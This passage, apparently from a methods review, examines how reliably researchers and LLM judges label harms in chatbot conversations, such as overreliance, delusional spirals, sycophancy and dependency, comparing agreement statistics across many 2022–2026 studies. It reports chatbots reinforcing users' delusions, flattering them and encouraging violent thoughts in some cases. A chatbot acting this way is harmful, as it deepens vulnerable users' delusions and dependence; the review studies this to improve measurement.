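The likely explanation is that raw agreement covers only turns that at least one coder flagged, while alpha covers all turns. The paper's reliability appendix defines raw agreement as the share of yes/no decisions on which coders agreed, but does not specify which turns are included. In an invented example, three coders read 10,000 turns, two apply a code to the same turn, and nobody applies it anywhere else. Only one of the three pairs of coders agrees on that turn, so raw agreement among flagged turns is 33%. Over all 10,000 turns, raw agreement exceeds 99.99% and alpha is 0.50.

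On this reading, the low raw agreement does not undermine the alphas, but it highlights how few turns some of them depend on. Of the 22 harm codes with an alpha, 16 had three or fewer confirmed instances, and eight of those had only one. The median alpha of 0.78 for harm codes is therefore weak evidence of how reliably coders would recognise most of these harms in new transcripts.

The median also leaves out codes on which the coders may have disagreed completely. Nguyen and colleagues report no alpha for 13 harm codes, including isolation, social exclusion and depression, because none had a confirmed instance. If one coder had marked isolation on five turns and no colleague had agreed, alpha would have been about zero, but the median would have excluded the code because it had no confirmed instance.

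### Common behaviours and rare ones

At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts, or 63.2%, but in only 9.8% of user turns. A transcript with one coded turn counts as much towards the 63.2% as a transcript with 294. Five transcripts contained 61% of the coded turns.

Two codes, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, account for 62% of all reliance labels. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider either behaviour harmful in itself, and neither necessarily involves the compulsion, exclusivity or lost autonomy they use to define overreliance. The 63.2% figure therefore does not estimate how many users were overreliant. Harm codes appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%.

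The behaviours closest to the definition were much rarer. Users claimed an exclusive bond with the chatbot in 16 turns and expressed less need for human company in five. Compulsive return appeared only once, partly because the code requires the user to report difficulty in stopping. It therefore misses someone who opens the app twenty times a night and never mentions it.

Many of the logs were also too short to show repeated returns. Among the 63 participants with usable timestamps, the median chat history covered 0.1 days (about two and a half hours). The team acknowledges that it may have missed behaviours that require evidence from several sessions. Compulsive return, the most clearly cross-session behaviour on the list, therefore had the least evidence and the lowest alpha.

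### Delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied longer chat histories, from 19 participants who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. One conversation contained 5,067 messages. The team, which included a psychiatrist, began with 53 codes and reduced them to 28. The codes cover user behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing suicidal thoughts, and chatbot behavior, such as claiming to have feelings or telling the user that their ideas have cosmic importance.

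There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label them all. For each code, the model received a message, the three messages before it and a definition with examples, and returned a score from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, but the researchers raised the threshold to 9 for codes concerning suicide or violence and for a few others. Over three rounds of hand coding, they had revised the definitions where they and the model disagreed.

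To check the final labels, the researchers took, for each code, ten messages the model had flagged and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three raters from a pool of seven, all co-authors, judged each message without seeing the model's answer. Fleiss' kappa among the raters was 0.613. Cohen's kappa between the model and the majority of raters was 0.566.

| Messages | Kappa among raters | Kappa between model and majority |
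|---|---|---|
| 280 random | 0.555 | 0.448 |
| 280 chosen from the model's flags | 0.444 | 0.264 |
| All 560 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Both overall figures are higher than those for either half of this enriched sample. Most raters saw the relevant code in 166 of the messages chosen from the model's flags but in only 25 of the random ones. Combining halves that differ this much in how often the code appears raises kappa.

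The random messages give a better idea of how the model performs on ordinary material. It flagged 49 of them, but a majority of raters agreed with only 19 of those flags. It also missed six messages in which the raters saw the code. The model flagged about twice as many random messages as the raters did.

This matters because the study's main prevalence figures, such as delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, come from the model's labels. The error varies by code. Across both halves of the sample, raters upheld 13 of 14 flags for a chatbot claiming to be sentient, but only 4 of 13 for a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user or the chat. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human coding.

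Agreement among the human raters also varied widely between codes:

| Code | Kappa among raters |
|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.86 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.79 |
| User endorses a delusion | 0.53 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 0.40 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 0.11 |
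| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | −0.07 |

Each figure comes from only 20 messages, so small differences mean little. Raters tended to agree when a code required a plain statement, such as "I have no one to talk to". They agreed less when they had to judge how much importance the chatbot was giving to an idea, or whether it had dismissed evidence. Romantic interest is an exception to this pattern, since its definition also requires an explicit expression. The code closest to what happened in Owen's conversation is dismissing counterevidence. No message received that label from all three raters, and four of the 20 received it from only one.

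Some disputes arose because the message and its context left the facts unclear. In one reply, the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife. One rater marked the reply as discouraging violence towards others, but the team later commented that it seemed to concern self-harm. The same review of disagreements cast doubt on the majority vote as a standard of correctness. In one case, the team thought that two of the three raters were probably wrong. In another, all three rejected a label that the model had applied, and the team conceded that the model might have been right.

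Two authors then read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). In the 560-message check, raters had upheld eight of ten flags for each code, so that small sample did not reveal that the flags for violent thoughts were much less accurate.

The full review does not show how many such messages the model missed, because the researchers read only those it had flagged. The ten random messages for each code were too few to show this either, since the researchers confirmed violent thoughts in only 82 of the roughly 180,000 user messages in the logs.

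The chatbot's responses did not receive the same complete review. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them. That figure relies on the model's label for facilitating violence, and raters had upheld only three of the ten flags for that label. The label may be more accurate right after a user expresses violent thoughts, but the study does not test this.

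### Coders who helped write the codebook

In both studies, the coders were authors who had discussed the definitions at length. They had useful expertise, but they also shared an understanding that may not appear in the written codebook. Their agreement shows that each team could apply its own codes consistently, but a new group with only the codebook might apply them less consistently.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, drawing on the same donated companion chats and on conversations from a four-week study of GPT-4.1. They developed five categories for users' messages and seven for chatbots' replies over ten rounds of 100 turns each. Two authors independently labelled 300 exchanges, with up to four earlier turns as context. Kappa was 0.66 when their main labels had to match and 0.81 when an optional second label could also count. The team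 attributes the gap to overlap between neighbouring categories, such as validating a feeling and expressing care.

*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) shows how much agreement can change during training, although it concerns psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations, not harm from chatbots. Two annotators coded ten dialogues at a time, then met to discuss disagreements and update the codebook. Their kappa was 0.496 in the first round, 0.426 in the second, 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth. The rise may reflect a better codebook, shared habits or both. Kappa for the full set of 200 dialogues was 0.639, but both annotators saw labels suggested by the same software, which may have increased their agreement.

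Coders who are not authors can also reach this level of agreement. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), four undergraduates trained for two weeks and then coded how engaged users were and how intimately they wrote, with an average kappa of 0.603. But the students were making two-way choices about single responses, so the result does not show that they could apply the 49 codes for relational risk.

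In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot that guides users through reflection, two coders calibrated by discussing 40 turns, then separately labelled 200 new ones. Kappa was at least 0.65 for 10 of the 12 fields and lower for the two rarest codes, "challenge" and "insight".

| Study | Coders | Context for each turn | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five authors, three to five per transcript | Surrounding dialogue | Median alpha 0.76 |
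| Moore and colleagues | Seven authors, three per message | Three earlier messages | Fleiss' kappa 0.613 |
| Chu and colleagues | Two authors | Up to four earlier turns | Cohen's kappa 0.66 |
| *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* | Two coders | Two earlier turns | Kappa at least 0.65 for 10 of 12 fields |

The coefficients suggest that trained people can often agree on what a single turn contains. The main exceptions are codes that are rare or loosely defined. The coefficients can't be compared directly because the samples and codes differ.

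### From coded turns to a judgement of the pattern

There is a good case for coding individual turns even when the harm lies in the whole conversation. Nguyen and colleagues translated ideas such as dependence into behaviours that a coder could observe, so that coders would not have to infer the user's psychological state. Two coders who disagree about whether a user claimed that only the chatbot understands them can reread the sentence. A disagreement about whether a 500-turn relationship is unhealthy is harder to resolve, because the coders may be remembering different parts of it or applying different ideas of a good life.

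Turn codes can also reveal patterns that no coder had to judge. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, a decline that no single reply shows. They only had to identify the questions in each reply, using a language model checked against human labels, and then compare the weeks.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used labels on individual messages to model how the delusional conversations developed. In their model, each delusional message changes the odds that later messages will also be delusional. These effects add up across messages, and each fades over later turns. The model fitted the logs better when it allowed chatbots to influence users as well as users to influence chatbots. On average, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones.

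Weaknesses in the labels carry over to such a model. Human agreement on delusional content was 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages, the same values Moore and colleagues obtained from 20 messages per code. The labelling model received the three preceding messages along with each message it labelled. If a delusional message made the labelling model more likely to flag the next one by mistake, the statistical model would count that error as influence.

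More context does not necessarily change the labels given to individual turns. Chu and colleagues had a language model relabel a fifth of their dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns of context, and the labels remained stable. Switching labelling models changed three to five times as many labels as extending the context from 4 turns to 16. This supports using short excerpts for codes such as "asks a question" or "offers advice", but it does not show that 16 turns are enough to recognise a month of withdrawal from friends, because none of the categories describes such a withdrawal.

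Changes across sessions can reveal things that a single session doesn't. In Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, 24 students talked to a voice agent in ten daily sessions and rated each one. A language model labelled the turns, with an average kappa of 0.62 against two human raters. Some sharp drops in the students' ratings were easier to predict from changes in their behaviour over earlier sessions than to detect from the session where they occurred. The sessions lasted about five minutes and the ratings covered things like enjoyment and familiarity, so the study is only indirect evidence about harm.

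Counting turns also cannot capture anything the codebook has no code for. Ruth's remark that the chatbot is easier to talk to than her friends might receive the code for exclusivity, but her four declined invitations and the chatbot's failure to suggest calling a friend would probably receive no code. The delusion code requires a belief that is impossible or extremely implausible. A colleague reading someone's email is neither, so the code would miss Owen's whole change from suspicion to certainty.

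Even with suitable codes, researchers need a rule for judging a whole conversation from its coded turns. If one coded turn is enough to flag a conversation, a coder who wrongly codes 1% of harmless turns, with each error independent of the others, would flag about 40% of harmless 50-turn conversations. Requiring several coded turns reduces these false alarms but may miss a brief conversation in which someone hands over an important decision.

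Nguyen and colleagues argue that combinations of behaviours matter more than any one code, but their coders did not label those combinations as harmful or harmless, so the median alpha of 0.76 does not apply to that judgement. Neither their study nor the study of delusional spirals had several coders independently rate the same whole conversations. Such ratings would have shown how much coding by turn raised agreement and how much of the pattern it missed.

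## Controlled tests with simulated conversations and altered labelling tasks

Researchers who code real chat logs cannot control what users write, so no two chatbots have the same conversation. In a simulation, a language model plays the user from fixed instructions, and researchers can send the same opening message to several chatbots and end every conversation at the same point. Because a simulated user cannot be harmed, these studies can test whether raters agree about a chatbot's behaviour but not whether the behaviour hurts anyone.

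### A 56-conversation audit of ChatGPT

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 with 14 opening messages. In one, the user suspected that vaccine contracts were hiding something, and in another, the user kept finding personal signs in overheard conversations. The language model Kimi K2 then played the user, with instructions to be a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. Each conversation had 20 user messages and 20 replies.

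The Princeton-led team ran every opening message with both models, once through the ordinary chat interface and once through the programming interface (API) that developers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two undergraduate research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, and so did GPT-5 as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to label or score conversations). Graders could mark several instances of a behaviour in one reply and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. The sum of these ratings is the reply's intensity for that behaviour.

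In the chat interface, the four negative behaviours had a combined average intensity of 7.40 per reply for ChatGPT-4o and 2.26 for ChatGPT-5. Through the API, the figures were 12.70 and 1.95, so testing ChatGPT-4o only through the API would have overstated the negative behaviour ordinary users encountered. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API, as graded by GPT-5. By October, the ratio had reversed.

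The graders' agreement on whether a behaviour was present in a reply varied widely (all figures are Cohen's kappa):

| Behaviour | Two humans | First human and GPT-5 | Second human and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help referral | 0.730 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 0.483 | 0.379 | 0.415 |
| Escalation | 0.446 | 0.533 | 0.486 |
| De-escalation | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.322 |
| Pushback | 0.244 | 0.335 | 0.301 |
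| Sycophancy | 0.195 | 0.325 | 0.232 |
| Redirection | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.379 |
| Harmful advice | 0.128 | 0.200 | 0.199 |

For help referral, graders only had to find a suggestion such as calling a crisis line. For sycophancy, they had to decide where politeness ends and overt praise begins, and for harmful advice, they had to imagine what might happen if the user followed it.

### Different labels for the same words

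Some of the disagreement was about which label to use. When only one grader had flagged a behaviour, Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the other had marked overlapping text with a different label. In the most common mismatch, one grader chose delusion reinforcement where the other chose escalation or harmful advice.

The definitions allow one reply to fit several labels. Escalation means raising the narrative or emotional tone, while delusion reinforcement means treating a delusional premise as true or introducing problematic ideas. In one conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials, followed by a fake internal denial. The offer raises the stakes of the story, supports its premise and could be harmful advice, so a grader could reasonably apply all three labels. Two graders who each pick only the most obvious label will often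 disagree.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes the same habit among people labelling harmful requests. They were supposed to judge each category separately, but sometimes filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm instead of non-violent crime. The language models in that study made a separate yes/no decision for each category, so choosing one did not rule out another. Human raters could work the same way, but they would have to read each conversation several times.

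Merging the labels removes this kind of disagreement, which is only part of the total. When Kirgis and colleagues kept only the distinction between positive and negative behaviour, kappa between the humans was 0.500, compared with 0.415 for all eight behaviours pooled. Graders still often differed over whether a reply contained anything to flag. Some replies also mixed positive and negative behaviour. One grader noted that ChatGPT-5 had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

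### Why the humans often agreed more with GPT-5

For six of the eight behaviours, each human's kappa with GPT-5 was higher than the kappa between the two humans, although the difference was tiny for help referral. The intensity scores showed a similar pattern, with a correlation across all behaviours of 0.41 between the humans and about 0.51 between each human and GPT-5.

Human graders can correlate more strongly with GPT-5 than with each other if GPT-5 grades more consistently than they do. If all graders respond to the same underlying quality and their errors are independent, the correlation between two of them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two humans with a reliability of 0.41 each would have a correlation of 0.41. A correlation of 0.51 with GPT-5 would then imply that GPT-5 had a reliability of about 0.63. This difference is plausible because GPT-5 graded everything,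 while each "human" in the table is probably several people with different thresholds. The paper's acknowledgements list 17 undergraduates who coded the transcripts.

Greater consistency does not show that GPT-5 is more accurate, since a shared reaction to mystical vocabulary would also raise the correlations. One grader described almost being misled by ChatGPT-5's elaborate language, which made it seem to be reinforcing a delusion when, on a closer reading, it was repeating the same content.

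Delusion reinforcement is an exception to the pattern for presence. The humans agreed with each other more than with GPT-5 about whether it was there, but their intensity scores correlated at only 0.37 with each other, compared with 0.56 and 0.54 with GPT-5's. The rank correlation between the humans was much higher, at 0.56. They apparently ordered the replies similarly but differed over how much to count in the worst ones, where one grader may mark a long passage as one instance and another as three.

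### Why the ranking of models survived

Kirgis and colleagues report that none of their main results depended on which grader they used. Each model's average in a given interface came from 560 human gradings, so many independent errors cancelled out. Swapping one negative label for another also left the negative total almost unchanged. The difference between the models was large too. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 differed by 5.14, more than three times the standard error of that difference if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent.

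The ranking is less certain for harmful advice, the label with the weakest agreement. ChatGPT-4o averaged 0.44 and ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.14, a gap of less than two standard errors.

A bias shared by the graders could also help explain why the ranking held. Some graders' notes compare the two models, and one remarks that a ChatGPT-4o conversation seemed more like GPT-5, so at least some graders knew which model they were reading. Someone who expects ChatGPT-4o to be worse may find more to flag. The LLM judge's instructions did not name the model, and it produced the same ranking, so expectations are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But this judge was a version of GPT-5, so it was not an ideal neutral party. Labels that can separate two models over hundreds of replies may still be too unreliable to decide whether a single reply was sycophantic.

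### Equal averages and opposite courses

In the chat interface, the average intensity of help referral was 0.81 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.85 for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o's referrals started high, peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined. ChatGPT-5's started low and built up until near the end. These curves are averages over 14 conversations per model, but two single conversations can differ in the same way, as in this invented example:

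| Average help referral | Exchanges 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Second conversation | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The first chatbot suggests professional help while the user's worry is still vague, but stops once the worry has become a conviction. The second suggests it when the user needs it most. Kirgis and colleagues argue that referrals should increase as a user persists in a delusion, and by that standard the second chatbot did better.

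Both conversations could get the same single score for how well the chatbot referred the user to help. One thoughtful rater might give more weight to the ending and another to the chatbot's prompt response early on, but readers couldn't tell the raters' reasoning from their scores. A single score loses even more information about drifting framing, because the order of the turns defines that harm.

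The graders noticed such changes even though the rubric had no place to record them. One wrote that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five exchanges, then switched at around the seventh and escalated rapidly. Another wrote that in one conversation ChatGPT-5 mostly reinforced delusions at first, and later redirected the user and referred them to help.

Labelling each reply separately also misses some problems. In one conversation, ChatGPT-5 kept urging the user to seek help until the user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, apparently while still typing. The chatbot responded positively to each development. Each reply could score well for referring the user to help, although the story as a whole made little sense.

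### Higher agreement in *Lost in Delusion*

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 exchanges each between six chatbots and users in growing distress. Each conversation with a delusional user had a counterpart in which the same person was distressed but not delusional. An LLM judge scored all of them. Five trained people checked its scoring on a sample of 180 exchanges, and at least two people rated 158 of these.

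The raters first read a rubric that described each level of the scale and gave an example for each measure, then a reference card about the three kinds of delusion in the data, and finally practised on examples that came with the correct answers and explanations. Two of them were authors and three were graduate students in computer science. Agreement was high on the safety measures and much lower on empathy:

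| What raters scored | Krippendorff's alpha among humans | Alpha between humans and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the user to support | 0.881 | 0.818 |
| Enables harm | 0.821 | 0.720 |
| Confirms the delusion | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.492 | 0.371 |
| Validates emotions | 0.402 | 0.549 |
| Encourages elaboration | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.273 | 0.311 |

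Agreement on confirming a delusion was 0.773, well above the 0.483 for delusion reinforcement in the ChatGPT audit. Better training and a more precise rubric may explain some of the difference. Aquilina and colleagues defined separate levels for challenging a delusion, continuing without addressing it and validating it. But they also drew a balanced sample, used a different coefficient and calculated it only on exchanges where at least one rater thought the measure applied, so the effect of the rubric alone is unknown.

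Differences within the study are easier to interpret because the raters had the same training and a similar rubric for every measure. Alpha still ranged from 0.273 to 0.881, so training evidently did not make "dismisses emotions" as clear as "directs the user to support".

The human raters could read the whole conversation, with the relevant exchange highlighted, but the LLM judge received at most the three previous exchanges. Their agreement on the safety measures was still good, which suggests that a short excerpt is often enough to judge whether one reply confirms a delusion. Neither the raters nor the LLM judge had to assess whether the chatbot had gradually come to accept the delusion.

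Two other raters, both with clinical psychology training, checked the simulated users' messages without seeing the rest of the conversation. Their ratings matched the intended level of distress well (weighted kappa 0.81) but the intended presence of a delusion less well (0.57). The simulator may sometimes have failed to express the delusion, or a delusion may be harder to recognise from a single message. Owen's remark about an odd look in the corridor, for example, would seem unremarkable on its own.

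Aquilina and colleagues built one measure of a pattern from labels on single replies. They had GPT-5.4 mark whether each reply accepted the user's premises, then counted how many replies in a row did. In conversations where the user was delusional and at risk of harm, longer runs went with fewer suggestions to seek support (a correlation of −0.44). In the matched conversations without delusions, the correlation was +0.26. Run length comes close to measuring drifting framing and does not require judging the whole conversation. However, the human agreement figures do not cover the labels for accepting premises, and the correlation does not show that the runs caused the later lack of suggestions to seek support.

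### Two LLM judges with the same ranking and different conclusions

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM judges on 800 simulated conversations with eight chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a computer science student and a recently widowed retiree. In conversations of up to 12 exchanges, the users increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three. In a control condition, the same users did none of these things.

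Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 scored each reply from 0, for maintaining boundaries, to 3, for actively reinforcing the user's behaviour. They used seven signals, six of which fed into the study's main scores. The judges agreed more about the average of a conversation's replies than about single replies, as one would expect when averaging removes some of the noise:

| Score | Rank correlation for single replies | Rank correlation for conversation averages |
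|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Attachment | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Dependency | 0.61 | 0.75 |

For the overall score, the correlation between conversation averages was 0.80. Much of this came from large differences between chatbots. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the correlation averaged only 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. It was highest for Gemini 3 Flash, whose scores varied widely, and low for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored near the bottom in almost every conversation, so the judges had few differences to rank. The 0.80 correlation is relevant to someone choosing between chatbots, while 0.47 is a better guide for a company looking for its own chatbot's worst conversations.

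The judges also used the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% that score. In the control condition, their overall averages were 0.29 and 1.21, respectively. They ranked the eight chatbots almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), but the highest chatbot score was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and 2.4 times the lowest with GPT-5.2.

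This affected the study's conclusions because its main tests compared replies under pressure with replies in the control condition. If a chatbot is reserved in ordinary conversation and slightly warmer under pressure, a judge who scores those replies 0 and 0.5 finds an effect, but a judge who scores both 1 finds none. Of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure raised the matching score, 22 were significant with Claude Sonnet 4's scores and 12 with GPT-5.2's. In seven of the 24, the two models' scores showed effects in opposite directions.

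Singh and colleagues say the rubric probably caused the difference. Its instructions were to score routine empathy towards a distressed user as 1 instead of 0 on the dependency signals, to avoid penalising ordinary kindness. GPT-5.2 seems to have applied this rule to all seven signals. The team narrowed the wording, but agreement on dependency barely changed (0.81 to 0.80) and agreement on anthropomorphism fell from 0.55 to 0.52.

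Changing the judge also affected one result in *Lost in Delusion*. Aquilina and colleagues tested whether prompting a chatbot to look for delusions and plan its reply made it suggest support more often, specifically to delusional users. The effect was not statistically significant with their main judge (p = 0.098), but it was with a second judge (p = 0.001). The two judges agreed with the human raters about equally well.

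*CoMPASS* used no human raters, so it cannot show which judge was closer to a sensible reading of the conversations. Singh and colleagues describe their results as claims about judge-scored proxies and recommend having people rate a subset with the same rubric.

### How much of the conversation raters see

The clearest experiment on context concerns film recommendations, not harm. In *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), crowd workers judged the same chat responses from 40 dialogues with none, some or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers rated each response for relevance to the request and usefulness to the user. When rating usefulness, they also saw the user's next message.

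| Earlier context | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

More context made raters agree more about relevance, probably because users stated their preferences early in the dialogue. Agreement about usefulness was lowest when raters saw the full dialogue. The whole history sometimes conflicted with the user's next message, for example when the system repeated a film suggestion and the user then said they would watch it. Raters resolved such conflicts differently.

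Only 15% of the usefulness labels stayed the same when raters saw the full dialogue instead of no context, although kappa was at least moderate in both conditions. Raters with less context tended to be more generous because they had seen nothing that counted against the response. Raters given single replies from Ruth's conversation might likewise agree that each one was kind and harmless. If they read the whole month of chats, they might agree less but come closer to identifying the problem.

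Siro and colleagues also tested shorter substitutes for the full dialogue. When raters saw the response together with the user's first request, kappa was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, the highest values in the study. With a GPT-4 summary instead of the first request, kappa was 0.60 for relevance and 0.63 for usefulness, and some raters said the summaries did not convey the user's emotion. The team cautions that the labels with the highest agreement may not have been the most accurate.

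Showing raters only Owen's first message and the chatbot's fourteenth turn would make the change in framing obvious, but it would hide anything Owen learned in between, so raters could not tell drift from a justified change of mind. If raters saw a summary instead, its writer would have to choose between saying that the colleague "reads Owen's email" and that the colleague "may be reading it", and that choice could determine the label.

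### Turn labels, thread labels and global ratings

Researchers who evaluate chatbot quality have long debated whether to rate single turns or whole conversations. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), which introduced the ABC-Eval method, started from the hypothesis that yes/no labels for behaviours in each turn would be more reliable and informative than rating scales or comparisons between chatbots. It divided 16 behaviours among eight tasks so that annotators looked for only a few at a time. The crowd workers had to train on three selected conversations before labelling any of the 400 in the dataset, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023).

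One of the ABC-Eval behaviours, self-contradiction, requires annotators to remember what the chatbot said earlier, but they can still point to the reply that contradicts it. Drifting framing has no single reply they can point to, so a yes/no label for each turn fits it less well.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared ratings after every reply with ratings at the end of a conversation and found that each method worked in only some cases. Rating single replies drew attention to small differences, while end-of-conversation ratings were better suited to qualities that can't be judged by adding up the individual replies.

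Raters can judge whole dialogues reliably. In *Interaction Matters* (2024), a study of conversations in English as a second language, agreement was above 0.6 for labels on words, utterances and whole dialogues. But the dialogue labels covered features such as how the speakers opened and closed the conversation, which raters can find in predictable places, while signs of dependence are more spread out.

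Longer material can also make raters unsure what to judge. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) reports an average kappa for empathy of 0.76 on single-turn items and 0.64 on multi-turn items, and attributes the difference to uncertainty about which turn to judge. However, the two sets contained different items, so the longer ones may have been harder.

By contrast, *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports higher agreement for groups of comments than for single comments (0.63 versus 0.58 among experts, and 0.54 versus 0.36 among crowd workers). However, the researchers derived the group labels from the comment labels instead of asking annotators to rate each group as a whole, and this can raise agreement automatically. If one person flags the second comment in a thread and another flags the fifth, they disagree about both comments but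 agree that the thread contains a problem.

Labels derived this way can still be useful. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared how often people on one forum and AI agents on another challenged each other. After correcting for disagreement between its automatic coder and human annotators, the study could no longer confirm a difference in the share of replies that were challenges. The difference in the share of threads with at least one challenge was more robust to the correction, although its margin of error was wide. A thread loses its label only if every reply coded as a challenge was coded wrongly, but under the same rule a single false positive is enough to flag a long, harmless conversation.

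### Rules that only one team shares

Longer discussion and more detailed guidelines usually increase agreement within a team. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested whether different teams also end up with the same rules. They gave six pairs of researchers the same one-sentence definitions and asked each pair to write guidelines for rating chatbot responses on appropriateness, information content and how human they seemed.

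Two of the pairs rated 50 responses, discussed their disagreements for up to half an hour and rated the same responses again, repeating this until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then repeated the process with new responses, on which agreement fell at first. Both pairs eventually reached the target, but agreement between members of different pairs remained lower than agreement within each pair. The other four pairs received new responses after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

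Lee and colleagues compare the process to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents. One team studying dependence might decide that "you're the only one who gets me" always counts as exclusivity, while another might require evidence that the user has stopped seeing friends. Both could report a kappa of 0.7 for what they call dependence, but their prevalence figures would not be comparable. Appropriateness had relatively high agreement even between pairs who had never spoken, which suggests that people start with a more similar idea of what it means. Two teams could test whether this is also true of dependence by developing their rules separately and then labelling the same conversations.

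### Marking where drift begins

Graders in the ChatGPT audit gave informal estimates in their comments of when a conversation changed, such as "around turn 7" or "around halfway through". Kirgis and colleagues published a selection of these comments but did not compare where two graders placed the change in the same conversation.

*CoMPASS* has an automatic equivalent, the first exchange at which a score reaches 2. Under pressure on all three dimensions at once, Gemini 3 Flash and the chatbot listed as GPT-5 both reached this threshold for anthropomorphism at a median of the fifth exchange, but Gemini's scores rose by an average of 0.34 per exchange while GPT-5's hardly rose. A single high-scoring reply crosses the threshold even if the next reply returns to normal, so this measure does not distinguish a lapse from the start of a drift.

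Asking raters to mark where the drift begins would raise its own problem, since drifting framing by definition has no single turn that makes the change. In Owen's conversation, one rater might choose the eighth turn, where the chatbot refers to "the pattern you have noticed", and another the fourteenth, where it advises him on how to behave. They may agree on what happened and differ only in how much certainty they require. Weighted kappa would suit this task because it gives partial credit for near misses. It also corrects for chance, which matters because two people who each picked one of the chatbot's ten replies at random would choose the same or neighbouring replies 28% of the time.

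None of these studies measured how closely people agree when marking where a drift starts. None randomly assigned raters to label the same chatbot conversations either turn by turn or as a whole for dependence or drifting framing, and none varied how much of a conversation human raters saw before labelling such a harm. Singh and colleagues have released all 800 of their transcripts, which could be used for these experiments.

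An experiment on drift would also need conversations in which the chatbot becomes more certain for a good reason. In one version of Owen's chat, he might find a record of a login from his colleague's computer, and in another he would find nothing. Without such pairs, raters could agree perfectly by marking every increase in certainty as drift, and the researchers could not tell that the raters had ignored the evidence.

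## Panels of clinicians and lay raters

Most of the raters in the studies so far were researchers, students or crowd workers. One response to weak agreement is to hire psychiatrists and psychologists instead, since they assess distress professionally. Another is to have many more people rate each conversation and average their ratings. Expertise should help if raters disagree because some don't know what to look for, and averaging should help if their errors are independent. Neither will help much if competent raters want different things from a chatbot.

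### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Each model had answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it.

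The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
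| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
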